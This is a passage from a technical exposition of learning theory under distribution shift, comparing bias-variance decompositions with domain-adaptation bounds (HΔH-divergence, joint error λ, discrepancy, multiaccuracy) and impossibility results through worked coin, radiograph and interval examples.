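The difference arises partly because total variation distance does not split cleanly into noise, bias and variance. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that only one family of loss functions does. That family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.8 and a learner forecasts 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chance, depending on its sample. The average forecast is 0.2 from the truth, and each forecast is 0.1 from the average.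 The squares of these distances, 0.04 and 0.01, add up to the average squared error of 0.05. The distances themselves add up to 0.3, but the average distance from the truth is only 0.2.

Variance is also a property of the training procedure, because it measures how much the predictors from different samples would vary, while C is a property of the single predictor the learner ended up with. If a learner copies the frequency from ten tosses of the 0.8 coin, its variance is 0.016 whatever the tosses are. C is 0 if the learner sees eight heads, which happens about 30% of the time, and 0.3 if it sees five.

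Sloman and colleagues do have a variance in their full theorem, but it is a variance between target tasks. For any positive margin α,

Pr(epistemic error ≥ α + B + C + D_learner) ≤ V/α²

where V is the largest variance, across target tasks, in the probability of any one event. For a target factory that makes equal numbers of 0.5 and 0.7 coins, V is 0.01. With α = 0.2, the chance of exceeding the margin is therefore at most 25%. (It is actually zero, since each coin is only 0.1 from the average.) Source data can't reduce V, because it describes how much the targets differ from each other.

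The biggest difference is that unlimited data can remove the bias–variance trade-off. When the training cases and the new cases come from one distribution, as they do in Geman and colleagues' analysis, a learner can escape the trade-off by becoming more flexible as its sample grows. For example, a learner might predict the average outcome of the k training cases most similar to the new one. A small k gives low bias and high variance, and a large k gives the opposite. But if k grows slowly enough with the sample, the chosen cases become both more numerous and more similar to the new one, so bias and variance both go to zero.

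Under distribution shift, the same recipe can bring B and C to zero, but it leaves the learner at distance D from the average target.

### Matching the terms

Among classical quantities, B is closest to approximation error, the shortfall of the best predictor in the class. Estimation error is the additional shortfall of the predictor the learner picks. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) treats these as other names for bias and variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two pairs as similar but not the same, and Brown and Ali (2024) examine the difference in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

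The shrinking learner can be biased even when its class contains every coin, which makes its approximation error zero. With w = 0.849, its average forecast is about 0.755 rather than the true 0.8. This bias comes from how the learner uses the data, so it counts as estimation error.

C covers the same mixture of variation from one sample to another, any systematic effect of the training method, and any failure of the optimiser to find a good member of the class.

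| Term | Nearest classical counterpart | With unlimited source data and a fixed class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Approximation error | Stays the same |
| C | Estimation error, including sampling variance and optimisation failure | Sampling part vanishes, the rest can remain |
| D_learner | None | Stays the same |

D_learner has no counterpart in the bias–variance decomposition, which has no second distribution to compare with. Epistemic error, in turn, excludes noise by definition. Sloman and colleagues account for noise when they turn their result into a bound on cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a forecast predicts actual outcomes. The bound adds a term for the entropy of the target task, which measures how unpredictable its outcomes are.

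### One estimator under both trade-offs

Let the shrinking learner train on the 0.8 coin and then forecast a target coin with a heads probability of 0.6. Its average forecast, 0.5 + 0.3w, misses the target by 0.3w − 0.1. The expected squared distance to the target is

(0.3w − 0.1)² + 0.16w²/n

and the best weight is

w = 0.03/(0.09 + 0.16/n)

This is exactly a third of the best weight for the source, at every sample size. For a target of 0.9 the numerator is 0.12, so the formula gives a weight above 1 with six or more tosses. Since w can't exceed 1, the best choice is then w = 1, which means using the observed frequency as the estimate.

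| Source tosses | Best w for the source (0.8) | Best w for a target of 0.6 | Best w for a target of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.849 | 0.283 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.983 | 0.328 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

With enough source data, shrinkage no longer reduces error on the source, but it still reduces error on the 0.6 target. The best weight for that target rises slightly with n, because the learner needs less shrinkage to control variance, and then levels off at one third.

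A learner that always uses the best weight for the source gets worse on the 0.6 target as it sees more source tosses. Before any tosses it forecasts 0.5, which is a squared distance of 0.01 from the target. Its expected squared distance rises to 0.0355 after 10 tosses and 0.0395 after 100, and it approaches 0.04. This is negative transfer, in which learning more from source data makes predictions on the target worse. With the best weight for the target, the expected squared distance after 100 tosses would be 0.0002.

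With a target of 0.9, as with the restricted coins, fitting the source fully is best. From six tosses on, shrinking adds more error than it removes by reducing variance.

Sloman and colleagues' terms fit this learner awkwardly. When w = 1/3, its forecasts are limited to values between 1/3 and 2/3, so P* is 2/3 and B is 0.133. With unlimited data it forecasts 0.6, so C is 0.067. For the 0.6 target, D_learner is −0.067, and the bound is 0.133 even though the forecast is exactly right. When w = 0.849, the learner can forecast 0.8, so B is 0 and the shrinkage appears only in C, as with early stopping.

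The trade-off becomes clearer if we replace P* with the forecast that the learner approaches with unlimited data. This changes the framework, but the terms then reflect the training method as well as the class. At w = 1/3, the limiting forecast is 0.2 from the source and 0 from the target, so the source-fit term is 0.2 and the shift term is −0.2. At w = 1, the two terms are 0 and 0.2. The restricted coin classes gave the same values at c = 0.6 and c = 0.8. Sampling variance is separate from both terms and vanishes as n grows.

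### Is shift only another form of bias?

One could object that none of this needs a new trade-off, because bias always depends on what one is trying to predict and can be measured against the target. In the formula for the 0.6 coin, (0.3w − 0.1)² is the squared bias relative to the target, 0.16w²/n is the variance, and the decomposition is exact.

As algebra, the objection is correct. But bias relative to the target behaves differently from ordinary bias. Let s be the source probability, t the target probability and f̄ the average forecast. Then

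(f̄ − t)² = (f̄ − s)² + 2(f̄ − s)(s − t) + (s − t)²

The first term is the ordinary squared bias, and the last is the square of the shift. The middle term is negative when the ordinary bias moves the forecast towards the target. With w = 1/3 and a target of 0.6, the three terms are 0.04, −0.08 and 0.04, which sum to zero. With the same shrinkage and a target of 0.9, they are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to a squared bias of 0.09.

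The usual way to reduce bias is to make the learner more flexible. Here, raising w above one third lowers the bias relative to the source but raises it relative to the 0.6 target, so the usual fix would make predictions on the target worse.

A modeller also can't tell from source data which case applies. They can estimate variance by retraining on resampled source data, and source error by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. But tosses of the 0.8 coin have the same distribution whether the target is 0.6 or 0.9, so any rule that chooses w from those tosses alone will choose the same way in both cases, though the best weights are far apart. Cross-validation estimates which weight is best for the source, and with more data it will more consistently choose a weight near 1.

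Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) met a related limit in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of language models. They split models' errors into bias and variance by asking one fixed model the same question many times, usually at least 30, so their variance comes from randomness in the prompts and answers, not from retraining. They could measure both bias and variance on multiple-choice questions because they knew the correct answers. For open-ended safety questions, which had no defined correct answer, they reported only how much the answers varied. Repeated sampling shows how much predictions vary, but measuring their bias requires a reference point, which for a learner under distribution shift is the target.

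## Domain-adaptation bounds and the learner's capacity to adapt

Source data alone can't show how the target distribution differs, but developers often have some target data too, such as thousands of unlabelled radiographs from a hospital. Domain adaptation studies learning from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, sometimes with a few target labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds a classifier's target error by the sum of three terms: its source error, a divergence between the source and target inputs, and the joint error λ, which is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single member of the model class can reach. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels.

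Each of these errors is the probability that a yes-or-no answer is wrong. Unlike epistemic error, it includes mistakes no learner could avoid.

### Deriving the bound

Let er_S(h) and er_T(h) be the source and target errors of a classifier h. Let dis_S(h, h′) be the probability that classifiers h and h′ give different answers on a source input, and let dis_T(h, h′) be the same probability for a target input. Measuring either probability requires inputs but no labels.

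The proof uses two facts about yes-or-no answers. If h is wrong on a case, then either h′ is wrong too or the two disagree, so er_T(h) ≤ er_T(h′) + dis_T(h, h′). And if h and h′ disagree on a case, one of them is wrong, so dis_S(h, h′) ≤ er_S(h) + er_S(h′).

Let h\* be the member of the class with the smallest sum of source and target error, so that λ = er_S(h\*) + er_T(h\*). By the first fact,

er_T(h) ≤ er_T(h\*) + dis_T(h, h\*)

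The next step replaces the disagreement on target inputs with the disagreement on source inputs, at the cost of the difference between them:

er_T(h) ≤ er_T(h\*) + dis_S(h, h\*) + |dis_T(h, h\*) − dis_S(h, h\*)|

Nobody knows h\*, so the proof replaces the last term with its largest possible value for any two members of the class:

½ d_HΔH = max over h, h′ in the class of |dis_T(h, h′) − dis_S(h, h′)|

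Here H is the model class, and HΔH is the set of regions on which two of its members disagree. The ½ appears because Ben-David and colleagues define the HΔH-divergence as twice this difference. Finally, the second fact splits dis_S(h, h\*) into er_S(h) + er_S(h\*), and the two errors of h\* add up to λ:

er_T(h) ≤ er_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ

### What the divergence measures

The divergence measures how well one can tell source inputs from target inputs by checking whether two classifiers in the class, h and h′, disagree on them. Suppose the inputs are an equal mix of both. If the best pair of classifiers gives the wrong origin for a fraction e of the inputs, then ½ d_HΔH = 1 − 2e. This quantity is 0 if the guesses are no better than chance, 0.8 if 10% of them are wrong, and 1 if they are all right.

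Total variation distance covers every event, but the divergence covers only events of the form "h and h′ disagree", so ½ d_HΔH is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller. For example, suppose the source scanner records brightness only in even numbers from 2 to 1,000, the target scanner only in odd numbers from 1 to 999, and each value is equally common. The event "even" has probability 1 at the source and 0 at the target, so the total variation distance is 1. But suppose the class contains only rules that predict yes above some cut-off. Two such rules disagree on the numbers between their cut-offs, and in any run of consecutive numbers, the counts of even and odd numbers differ by at most one. So ½ d_HΔH is 1/500, or 0.002. If the correct cut-off is 500 at both hospitals, λ is 0, and a rule with a source error of 5% has a target error of at most 5.2%.

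The bound as a whole can still be looser than one that uses total variation. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound without λ, which instead adds the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. In course slides, Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derive a slightly tighter version:

er_T(h) ≤ er_S(h) + total variation distance + average difference in labels

If nothing shifts, the last two terms are zero and the bound is exact. Feng and Tian point out that the bound with λ is still three times the true error for the best member of the class. If that member is wrong 10% of the time, λ is 20% and the bound on its error is 30%.

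The proof depends on the disagreement regions. An earlier bound, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), compared only how often each classifier predicts "yes" in the two domains, which is not enough. Suppose half of the source radiographs show both a lung shadow and a metal marker, and the rest show neither. In the target domain, half show only the shadow and half only the marker. Patients have pneumonia exactly when there is a shadow, and the class contains two rules, one predicting "yes" when there is a shadow and the other when there is a marker. Each rule predicts "yes" half the time in both domains, so the 2006 distance is zero. The marker rule makes no source errors, and λ is zero because the shadow rule is always right. The 2006 bound would therefore put the marker rule's target error at zero, but the rule is wrong on every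 target patient. The two rules agree on all source inputs and disagree on all target inputs, so ½ d_HΔH is 1, and the 2010 bound gives the correct error of 1.

For a rich model class, the divergence can be as unhelpful as total variation distance. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was almost never wrong. If a model class contains both a detector this accurate for one hospital and a rule that always answers no, the two disagree on nearly all images from that hospital and almost none from the other. Then ½ d_HΔH is close to 1, and the bound allows almost any target error rate.

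Estimating the divergence also has a sampling cost. With m unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension v, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if one adds

4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m]

to the estimate. For v = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.58 with 1,000 inputs from each domain and 0.20 with 100,000. Finding the pair of classifiers that best separates the samples is also computationally hard, even for linear classifiers. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues train one linear classifier to tell the domains apart and use its error. This can only underestimate the divergence on the samples, so the result is a useful indicator but not a guarantee.

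### λ as capacity to adapt

Redko and colleagues write that λ "can be seen as a measure of capacity to adapt", and Ben-David and colleagues say that h\* embodies their "notion of adaptability". However, a large λ means little capacity to adapt. λ is a property of a model class and a pair of domains, not of a trained predictor. A small λ means that some member of the class does well in both domains, but the learner may not choose that member.

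Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. Feng and Tian reach a similar conclusion from convergence rates, because with few target labels, the error in an estimate of λ shrinks no faster than the error of a classifier trained on those labels alone.

Researchers therefore usually assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so in an experiment on Amazon reviews, where a classifier trained mostly on reviews of other products had to recognise positive reviews of clothing. The assumption is plausible for this task because one list of positive and negative words should work for most products. Training on reviews of more distant product types led to higher errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts.

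The same theory gives a rule for combining source labels with a few target labels. Let A be the sum of ½ d_HΔH, the error term for estimating it from samples, and λ. Once there are more than about v/A² labelled target examples, the theory's bound is lowest when the source data has zero weight, however much of it there is. With values close to those of the review experiment, v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. Below it, a large source sample can help because it reduces sampling error by more than the shift adds to the error.

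### How a richer class changes each term

Adding predictors to a class can only lower its best source error and λ, because both are minimums over the class. It can only raise the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of predictors, and the sampling-error term, which grows with the VC dimension. Redko and colleagues give an example of two samples that a nonlinear classifier can separate but a linear one can't, so the divergence between them is larger for the nonlinear class. A class that contains only "always yes" and "always no" has a divergence of zero for every pair of domains. For the class of all possible classifiers, ½ d_HΔH equals the total variation distance.

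Feng and Tian describe a "bias-variance" trade-off in a related bound, whose terms are the best target error in the class, a sampling error, and penalties for the shift in inputs and labels. Enlarging the class lowers the best error and raises the sampling error but leaves the penalties unchanged, so this is the classical trade-off with a constant added. The shift enters the trade-off only if its penalty depends on the class, as the HΔH-divergence does. In Sloman and colleagues' theory, replacing D with D_learner also brings the shift into the trade-off.

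*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which these changes are easy to calculate. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above.

Suppose the class contains only cut-off rules, which output 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. The rule "1 above −1/2" is right on every source input but wrong on half the target inputs, because it outputs 1 on all of them and half have label 0. No cut-off rule has a lower total error across the two domains, so λ is 1/2. If the class also contains intervals, λ is 0, because the rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is always right in both domains.

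But the source data don't determine that interval, because every interval that starts at −1/2 and ends at or beyond 0 fits them perfectly. If the learner chooses one that ends before 1, it misses every positive target case and so gets half of the target cases wrong. It also gets half wrong if the interval ends beyond 2, because it then labels every target case positive.

| Class | Best source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Sum | Target error of the best source fit |
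| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant answers | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Cut-offs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Intervals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1/2 |

On these inputs, each class can produce every labeling that the class above it can. Moving from constants to cut-offs lowers the source error and λ by 1/2 each but raises the divergence by 1, so the bound stays the same. The divergence can't rise further, so adding intervals lowers the bound. But the bound is still at least 1 for every class, and an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the target error for any of them.

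### Matching the domains can raise λ

If the divergence is too large, a developer can try changing how the inputs are represented. Ben-David and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a program that labels words by part of speech, using the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. They compared the original three million features, 200 random combinations of those features, and structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur together with a small set of features that are common in both domains.

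| Representation | Training loss on the source | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

Random combinations made the domains look alike but lost the information needed for the task. Structural correspondence learning kept most of that information and had the lowest target error, although it fit the source less well than the original features did.

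Later methods do this with neural networks. One part of the network learns features that let a classifier predict the source labels but don't let a second network distinguish source from target. This lowers the source error and the divergence but doesn't control λ. Zhao and colleagues' example shows how that can fail. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains uniform on [0, 1], so the divergence is zero for every hypothesis class. But the source label is 1 above 1/2 and the target label is 1 below 1/2, so any classifier is wrong in exactly one domain at every point. Its source and target errors add up to 1, and therefore λ is 1.

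A classifier that fits the folded source perfectly is wrong on every target case, whereas intervals that fitted the original source were wrong on at most half. But the bound for intervals is still 1, because folding lowers the divergence by exactly as much as it raises λ. Someone who tracked only the source error and the divergence would think that folding had solved the problem.

Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version in a network trained to adapt between two sets of handwritten digits and a set of photographed house numbers. In four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences between the datasets in how often each digit appears, and prove a lower bound on the joint error for such cases.

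They also propose replacing λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, taken over source or target inputs, whichever average is smaller. This term is zero under covariate shift, but in their own example it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to extend each rule beyond its own domain. They extend the source rule as "1 above −1/2" and the target rule as "1 below 3/2", which makes the term 1/2. Using the interval rule for both domains would make the term 0 without changing any label that can occur. The original problem therefore counts as covariate shift under one description and not under the other. λ avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on labels that can occur.

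Zhao and colleagues say their bound is tighter for classifiers that output 0 inside an interval and 1 outside it, and they give λ as 1 for this class. But the classifier that outputs 0 from −1 to −1/2 and 1 elsewhere is wrong only on half of the target inputs, so λ is 1/2, the same as the corresponding term in their bound.

Zhang and Harada (2019), in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, try to penalise an increase in the joint error during training. Their method considers pairs of candidate labelling rules, one for the source and one for the target, and trains the features against the worst pair. Without limits on the candidates, the penalty would be too pessimistic to be useful. The source candidate has to fit the source labels, but there are no target labels to constrain the target candidate, so the developer has to decide how well that candidate should fit the source.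 The method had lower errors than its competitors in almost all of their digit tests. It still relies on an assumption about how the target labels relate to the source labels, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

### Other losses and single predictors

The HΔH-divergence applies only to right-or-wrong errors. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) generalises it to other losses, such as the size of an error in predicting a number. Any two predictors in the class have an average loss relative to each other on source inputs and another on target inputs. The paper's discrepancy distance is the largest difference between these two averages over all pairs of predictors in the class. For right-or-wrong errors, it equals ½ d_HΔH.

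Their bound also avoids the factor of three. Let h_S be the best source predictor in the class and h_T the best target predictor. For right-or-wrong errors, the bound is

er_T(h) ≤ er_T(h_T) + dis_S(h, h_S) + dis_S(h_S, h_T) + discrepancy

If the source and target distributions are the same, h_S and h_T can be the same predictor, and for h = h_S the bound reduces to the lowest error in the class. When the distributions differ, neither bound is always tighter. Redko and colleagues describe the terms containing h_T as another measure of the capacity to adapt. Computing these terms, like computing λ, requires target labels.

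Both divergences consider the worst pair of predictors, but the proof needs only pairs that include the predictor the learner actually chose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, build a measure on this idea for classifiers that score several possible labels, and turn it into a training method. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers, the discrepancy of a predictor h is

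disc(h) = max over f in the class of [dis_T(h, f) − dis_S(h, f)]

This discrepancy can replace ½ d_HΔH in the bound, and it is never larger. In the interval example, a rule that answers 1 from −1/2 to b, with b between 1 and 2, has a discrepancy equal to the largest of b − 1, 2 − b and 1/2. At b = 3/2 this is 1/2, so if λ is 0, the target error is at most 1/2. With ½ d_HΔH, the bound was 1, which any error rate satisfies.

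Minimising the discrepancy leads to b = 3/2, which is the correct interval only by luck. The calculation uses only the target inputs, so it favours the middle of their range regardless of where the label changes. If the label changed at 1.1, the same rule would be wrong on 40% of target cases, although the guarantee of 1/2 would still hold.

Not every refinement of this kind is usable. *Localised* discrepancies compare only some of the predictors in the class. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) argues that a learner can't estimate some of these discrepancies in standard domain adaptation, so no algorithm can use bounds that contain them. A learner can estimate the discrepancy of a given predictor, because it depends only on unlabelled inputs, but computing it can be very slow.

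### Removing the source error from the guarantee

A learner that fits the source as well as its class allows has a guarantee of the best source error plus λ plus disc(h). λ already includes a source error, so the bound counts errors on the source twice. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the separate source error by training for a different goal. The shift-multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

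SMA(h) = max over f in the class of [dis_T(h, f) − er_S(f)]

If SMA(h) is zero, h disagrees with each f in the class on target inputs no more often than f is wrong on the source. So h has to agree on most target inputs with every predictor that fits the source well, but it can disagree more often with those that fit badly. The definition uses source labels and target inputs but no target labels.

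The guarantee follows by comparing h with h\*:

er_T(h) ≤ er_T(h\*) + dis_T(h, h\*) ≤ er_T(h\*) + er_S(h\*) + SMA(h) = λ + SMA(h)

To limit SMA(h), Stavropoulos adds and subtracts dis_S(h, f), which splits the expression into a discrepancy and a quantity that depends only on the source:

SMA(h) ≤ disc(h) + MA(h), where MA(h) = max over f in the class of [dis_S(h, f) − er_S(f)]

MA(h) is the multiaccuracy error, a measure from research on algorithmic fairness, and is never larger than er_S(h). If h may give random answers, known algorithms can bring MA(h) close to zero even when every member of the class fits the source badly. The target error is then at most λ + disc(h), plus a margin that training can make arbitrarily small.

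For example, suppose 30% of source patients have pneumonia, the images contain no information about which ones, and the class contains only "always yes" and "always no". The best source fit is "always no", with an error of 0.3. Its multiaccuracy error is also 0.3, because it disagrees with "always yes" on every patient, while "always yes" is wrong on only 70% of them. A predictor that outputs yes at random 30% of the time has a multiaccuracy error of zero, because it disagrees with "always yes" 70% of the time and with "always no" 30% of the time, which match the error rates of the two rules. Both predictors have a discrepancy of zero, because how often they disagree with the two rules doesn't depend on the images.

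| Share of target patients with pneumonia | λ | Error of "always no" | Error of the random predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, as at the source | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The random predictor has a better guarantee than "always no": λ rather than λ + 0.3. It makes more errors than "always no" if nothing shifts, but fewer if pneumonia becomes much more common. This is again a trade-off between fitting the source and resisting shift, and it doesn't depend on the sample size or the richness of the class.

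Stavropoulos proves that SMA(h) is the smallest term that can be added to λ for the guarantee to hold under every possible labelling of the target inputs, so any analysis that gives a smaller term for the same predictor must rely on an assumption about the target labels. A separate procedure can turn an algorithm that finds multiaccurate predictors into one that finds a nearly optimal source fit, but in this example the resulting predictor would have to be close to "always no".

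λ remains in the guarantee. Mansour and colleagues suggested giving the source examples different weights, so that the source inputs resemble the target inputs more closely. Stavropoulos leaves the weights alone, because changing them can raise λ by any amount, and without target labels the developer would not notice. In the folded version of the interval example, the perfect source fit has a shift-multiaccuracy error of zero and is still wrong on every target case, because λ is 1.

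### Comparing λ with the learner's shift term

λ and D_learner both describe how a class copes with a particular shift, but they refer to different predictors. λ refers to the best compromise between source and target, and D_learner to the best source approximation, P\*.

To compare them directly, replace the error rates in λ with total variation distances. The new quantity, λ_TV, is the smallest value of d(P, S) + d(P, T) for any P in the class. For P\*, this sum is B + (B + D_learner). Since P\* is only one candidate, and the triangle inequality makes the sum at least D for every candidate,

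D ≤ λ_TV ≤ 2B + D_learner

For example, a learner might choose among coins with heads probabilities up to c, with a source coin of 0.8 and a target coin of 0.6. For any coin from 0.6 to 0.8, the distances to the source and target coins add up to 0.2, so λ_TV is 0.2 both for c = 0.6 and for c = 0.8. But the best source fit matches the target exactly when c = 0.6 and misses it by 0.2 when c = 0.8. D_learner reflects this difference, rising from −0.2 to 0.2. Enlarging a class can never raise λ, even when it raises D_learner, so λ can't show that a restriction helps by keeping a learner away from a bad choice.

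Like D_learner, λ is the same for two networks with the same architecture, even if only one has learned to recognise the hospital. The newer adaptation bounds can differ between the two networks because their source errors and predictor-specific discrepancies can differ. These bounds can also reflect early stopping and other parts of inductive bias that D_learner omits.

The two theories also treat covariate shift differently. In the example with the shadow and the marker, the correct diagnosis for a given image is the same at both hospitals, and only the mix of images changes. In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, the divergence is 1 and λ is 0. Sloman and colleagues compare the distributions of labels given the image, so D and D_learner are both 0. If a learner picks the marker rule, its error on a target image counts as a convergence gap, C, of 1. More source data won't close this gap,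 because no source image has only one of the two features.

After folding, the interval example has the opposite pattern. The inputs match but the labels are reversed, so the divergence is 0 and λ is 1. In Sloman and colleagues' terms, B is 0 and D_learner is 1 for a class that contains the source rule.

| Example | ½ d_HΔH | λ | D_learner | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker rule, only the mix of images changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
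| Folded inputs, labels reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both examples the learner fits the source perfectly and is wrong on every target case.

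## Limits on learning a target from source data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can always avoid such failures, however it uses the unlabelled target inputs. The result holds for any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, even if the learner may output a classifier outside the model class.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" covers three assumptions: the divergence ½ d_HΔH is small, the joint error λ is small, and the shift is a covariate shift. The first two together guarantee a low target error. The best source classifier in the class has a source error of at most λ, so by the domain-adaptation bound its target error is at most 2λ + ½ d_HΔH. If either of these two assumptions fails, assuming covariate shift can't make up for it.

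### Why unlabelled inputs can't settle the labels

In the last section's two-scanner example, the source has only even brightness values and the target has only odd ones. The divergence is tiny because the class contains only rules that predict "yes" above some cut-off. If the correct label for every source image is "no", the correct labels for the target images could be all "no" or all "yes". Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no brightness value occurs in both domains, so no input has two different labels.

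The learner sees the same data in both cases, so whatever it predicts for a target image is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its target errors in the two cases therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. More source examples or more unlabelled target images don't change this. By the theorem, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Here λ is 0 if the target images are all "no" and 1 if they are all "yes", so assuming that λ is small would exclude the second case.

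A small λ without a small divergence fails in a similar way. Suppose the source values run from 1 to 500 and are all "no", while the target values run from 501 to 1,000 and are either all "no" or all "yes". (The paper's construction is more elaborate.) λ is 0 in both cases, because a cut-off of 1,000 makes no errors in the first and a cut-off of 500 makes none in the second. But the divergence is 1, and the learner still can't tell which case it is in.

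The covariate shift assumption helps so little because it only constrains the labels of inputs that occur in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the two samples will rarely share an input, so almost any labels are consistent with the assumption. Radiographs are an example, since two of them are practically never identical.

Requiring the domains to overlap can still leave the problem very hard, as *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows. Suppose half of all possible inputs are "yes" and half are "no". The source covers all of them evenly, and the target covers either only the "yes" half or only the "no" half. Every target input is then at least half as likely in the source as in the target. A single target label would reveal which half the target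 covers. Without one, the learner has to find a target input that also appears among its labelled source examples. As in the birthday problem, that takes a number of samples proportional to the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, the formula that Redko and colleagues give for the theorem implies that a learner needs at least 775,000 source examples and unlabelled target inputs in total to achieve an error of at most 10% with 90% probability.

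### Reweighting and refusing

Ben-David and colleagues also construct two problems, one where reweighting the source examples to resemble the target inputs is ideal and one where it is disastrous. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is "yes" below 0.85, "no" from 0.85 to 0.95, and "yes" above 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95, and the class contains the rules that predict "yes" below some cut-off.

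The rule with the lowest source error has its cut-off at 0.85. It is wrong on 5% of the source and predicts "no" for every target input. Reweighting discards the source examples below 0.95. The remaining examples are all labelled "yes", so the learner then predicts "yes" for every target input.

| Target labels | λ | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
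| All "yes" | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| All "no" | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The learner has the same data in both rows. If the inputs above 0.95 alternate between the domains, as the scanners' values do, both rows also satisfy covariate shift.

Another option is testable learning, a setting that Stavropoulos develops further, in which the learner must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution but may reject otherwise. If it accepts, its target error must be within a small margin ε of λ plus the best source error. A learner whose target values all lie above its source values could therefore reject. With the even and odd values, a learner that compares the samples using only cut-off rules would detect almost no shift and accept. But if the target labels are all "yes", λ is 1 and the guarantee allows any error.

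Refusing can also require a lot of computation. For linear classifiers on k normally distributed inputs, known algorithms take roughly k^(1/ε²) time. Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms, including common methods such as gradient descent, needs time that grows at least as fast as k to a power proportional to 1/ε.

### Matched features and unequal class frequencies

Many adaptation methods train a network so that its features have similar distributions in both domains. If the class proportions differ between the domains, this makes some errors unavoidable.

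Suppose 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients have pneumonia, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier that uses only those features then predicts "yes" equally often in both. Call this frequency q. Errors are the only reason why the predicted frequency can differ from the true one:

P(predicted yes) − P(truly yes) = P(false alarm) − P(missed case)

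Both probabilities on the right are shares of all patients, and they add up to the error rate, so their difference can't be larger than the error rate. Therefore

er_S ≥ |q − 0.5| and er_T ≥ |q − 0.9|

Wherever q lies, its distances from 0.5 and 0.9 add up to at least 0.4, so

er_S + er_T ≥ 0.4

A classifier that fits the source perfectly has q = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of target patients. The matching causes these errors, even when the task is easy. For example, if a lung shadow always indicated pneumonia at both hospitals, a classifier that used the shadow would make no errors. But 50% of source images and 90% of target images would have the shadow, so a network with matched features couldn't represent it faithfully.

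The limit is weaker when the two feature distributions match only partially. If the total variation distance between them is t, the frequencies of "yes" predictions can differ by up to t, so the errors must add up to at least 0.4 − t.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version with a different distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of two distributions is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the distribution halfway between them. With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1, and its square root, d_JS, obeys the triangle inequality. Let Y_S and Y_T be the distributions of labels in the two domains, and Z_S and Z_T the distributions of features. If d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≥ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), then

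er_S + er_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and then to the true target labels. The first and last steps are at most √er_S and √er_T. The middle step is at most d_JS(Z_S, Z_T), because computing predictions from features can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. This gives

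d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √er_S + √er_T

and the theorem follows because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b). The condition is necessary because if the features differed more than the labels, the difference in the brackets would be negative, and squaring it would produce a false bound.

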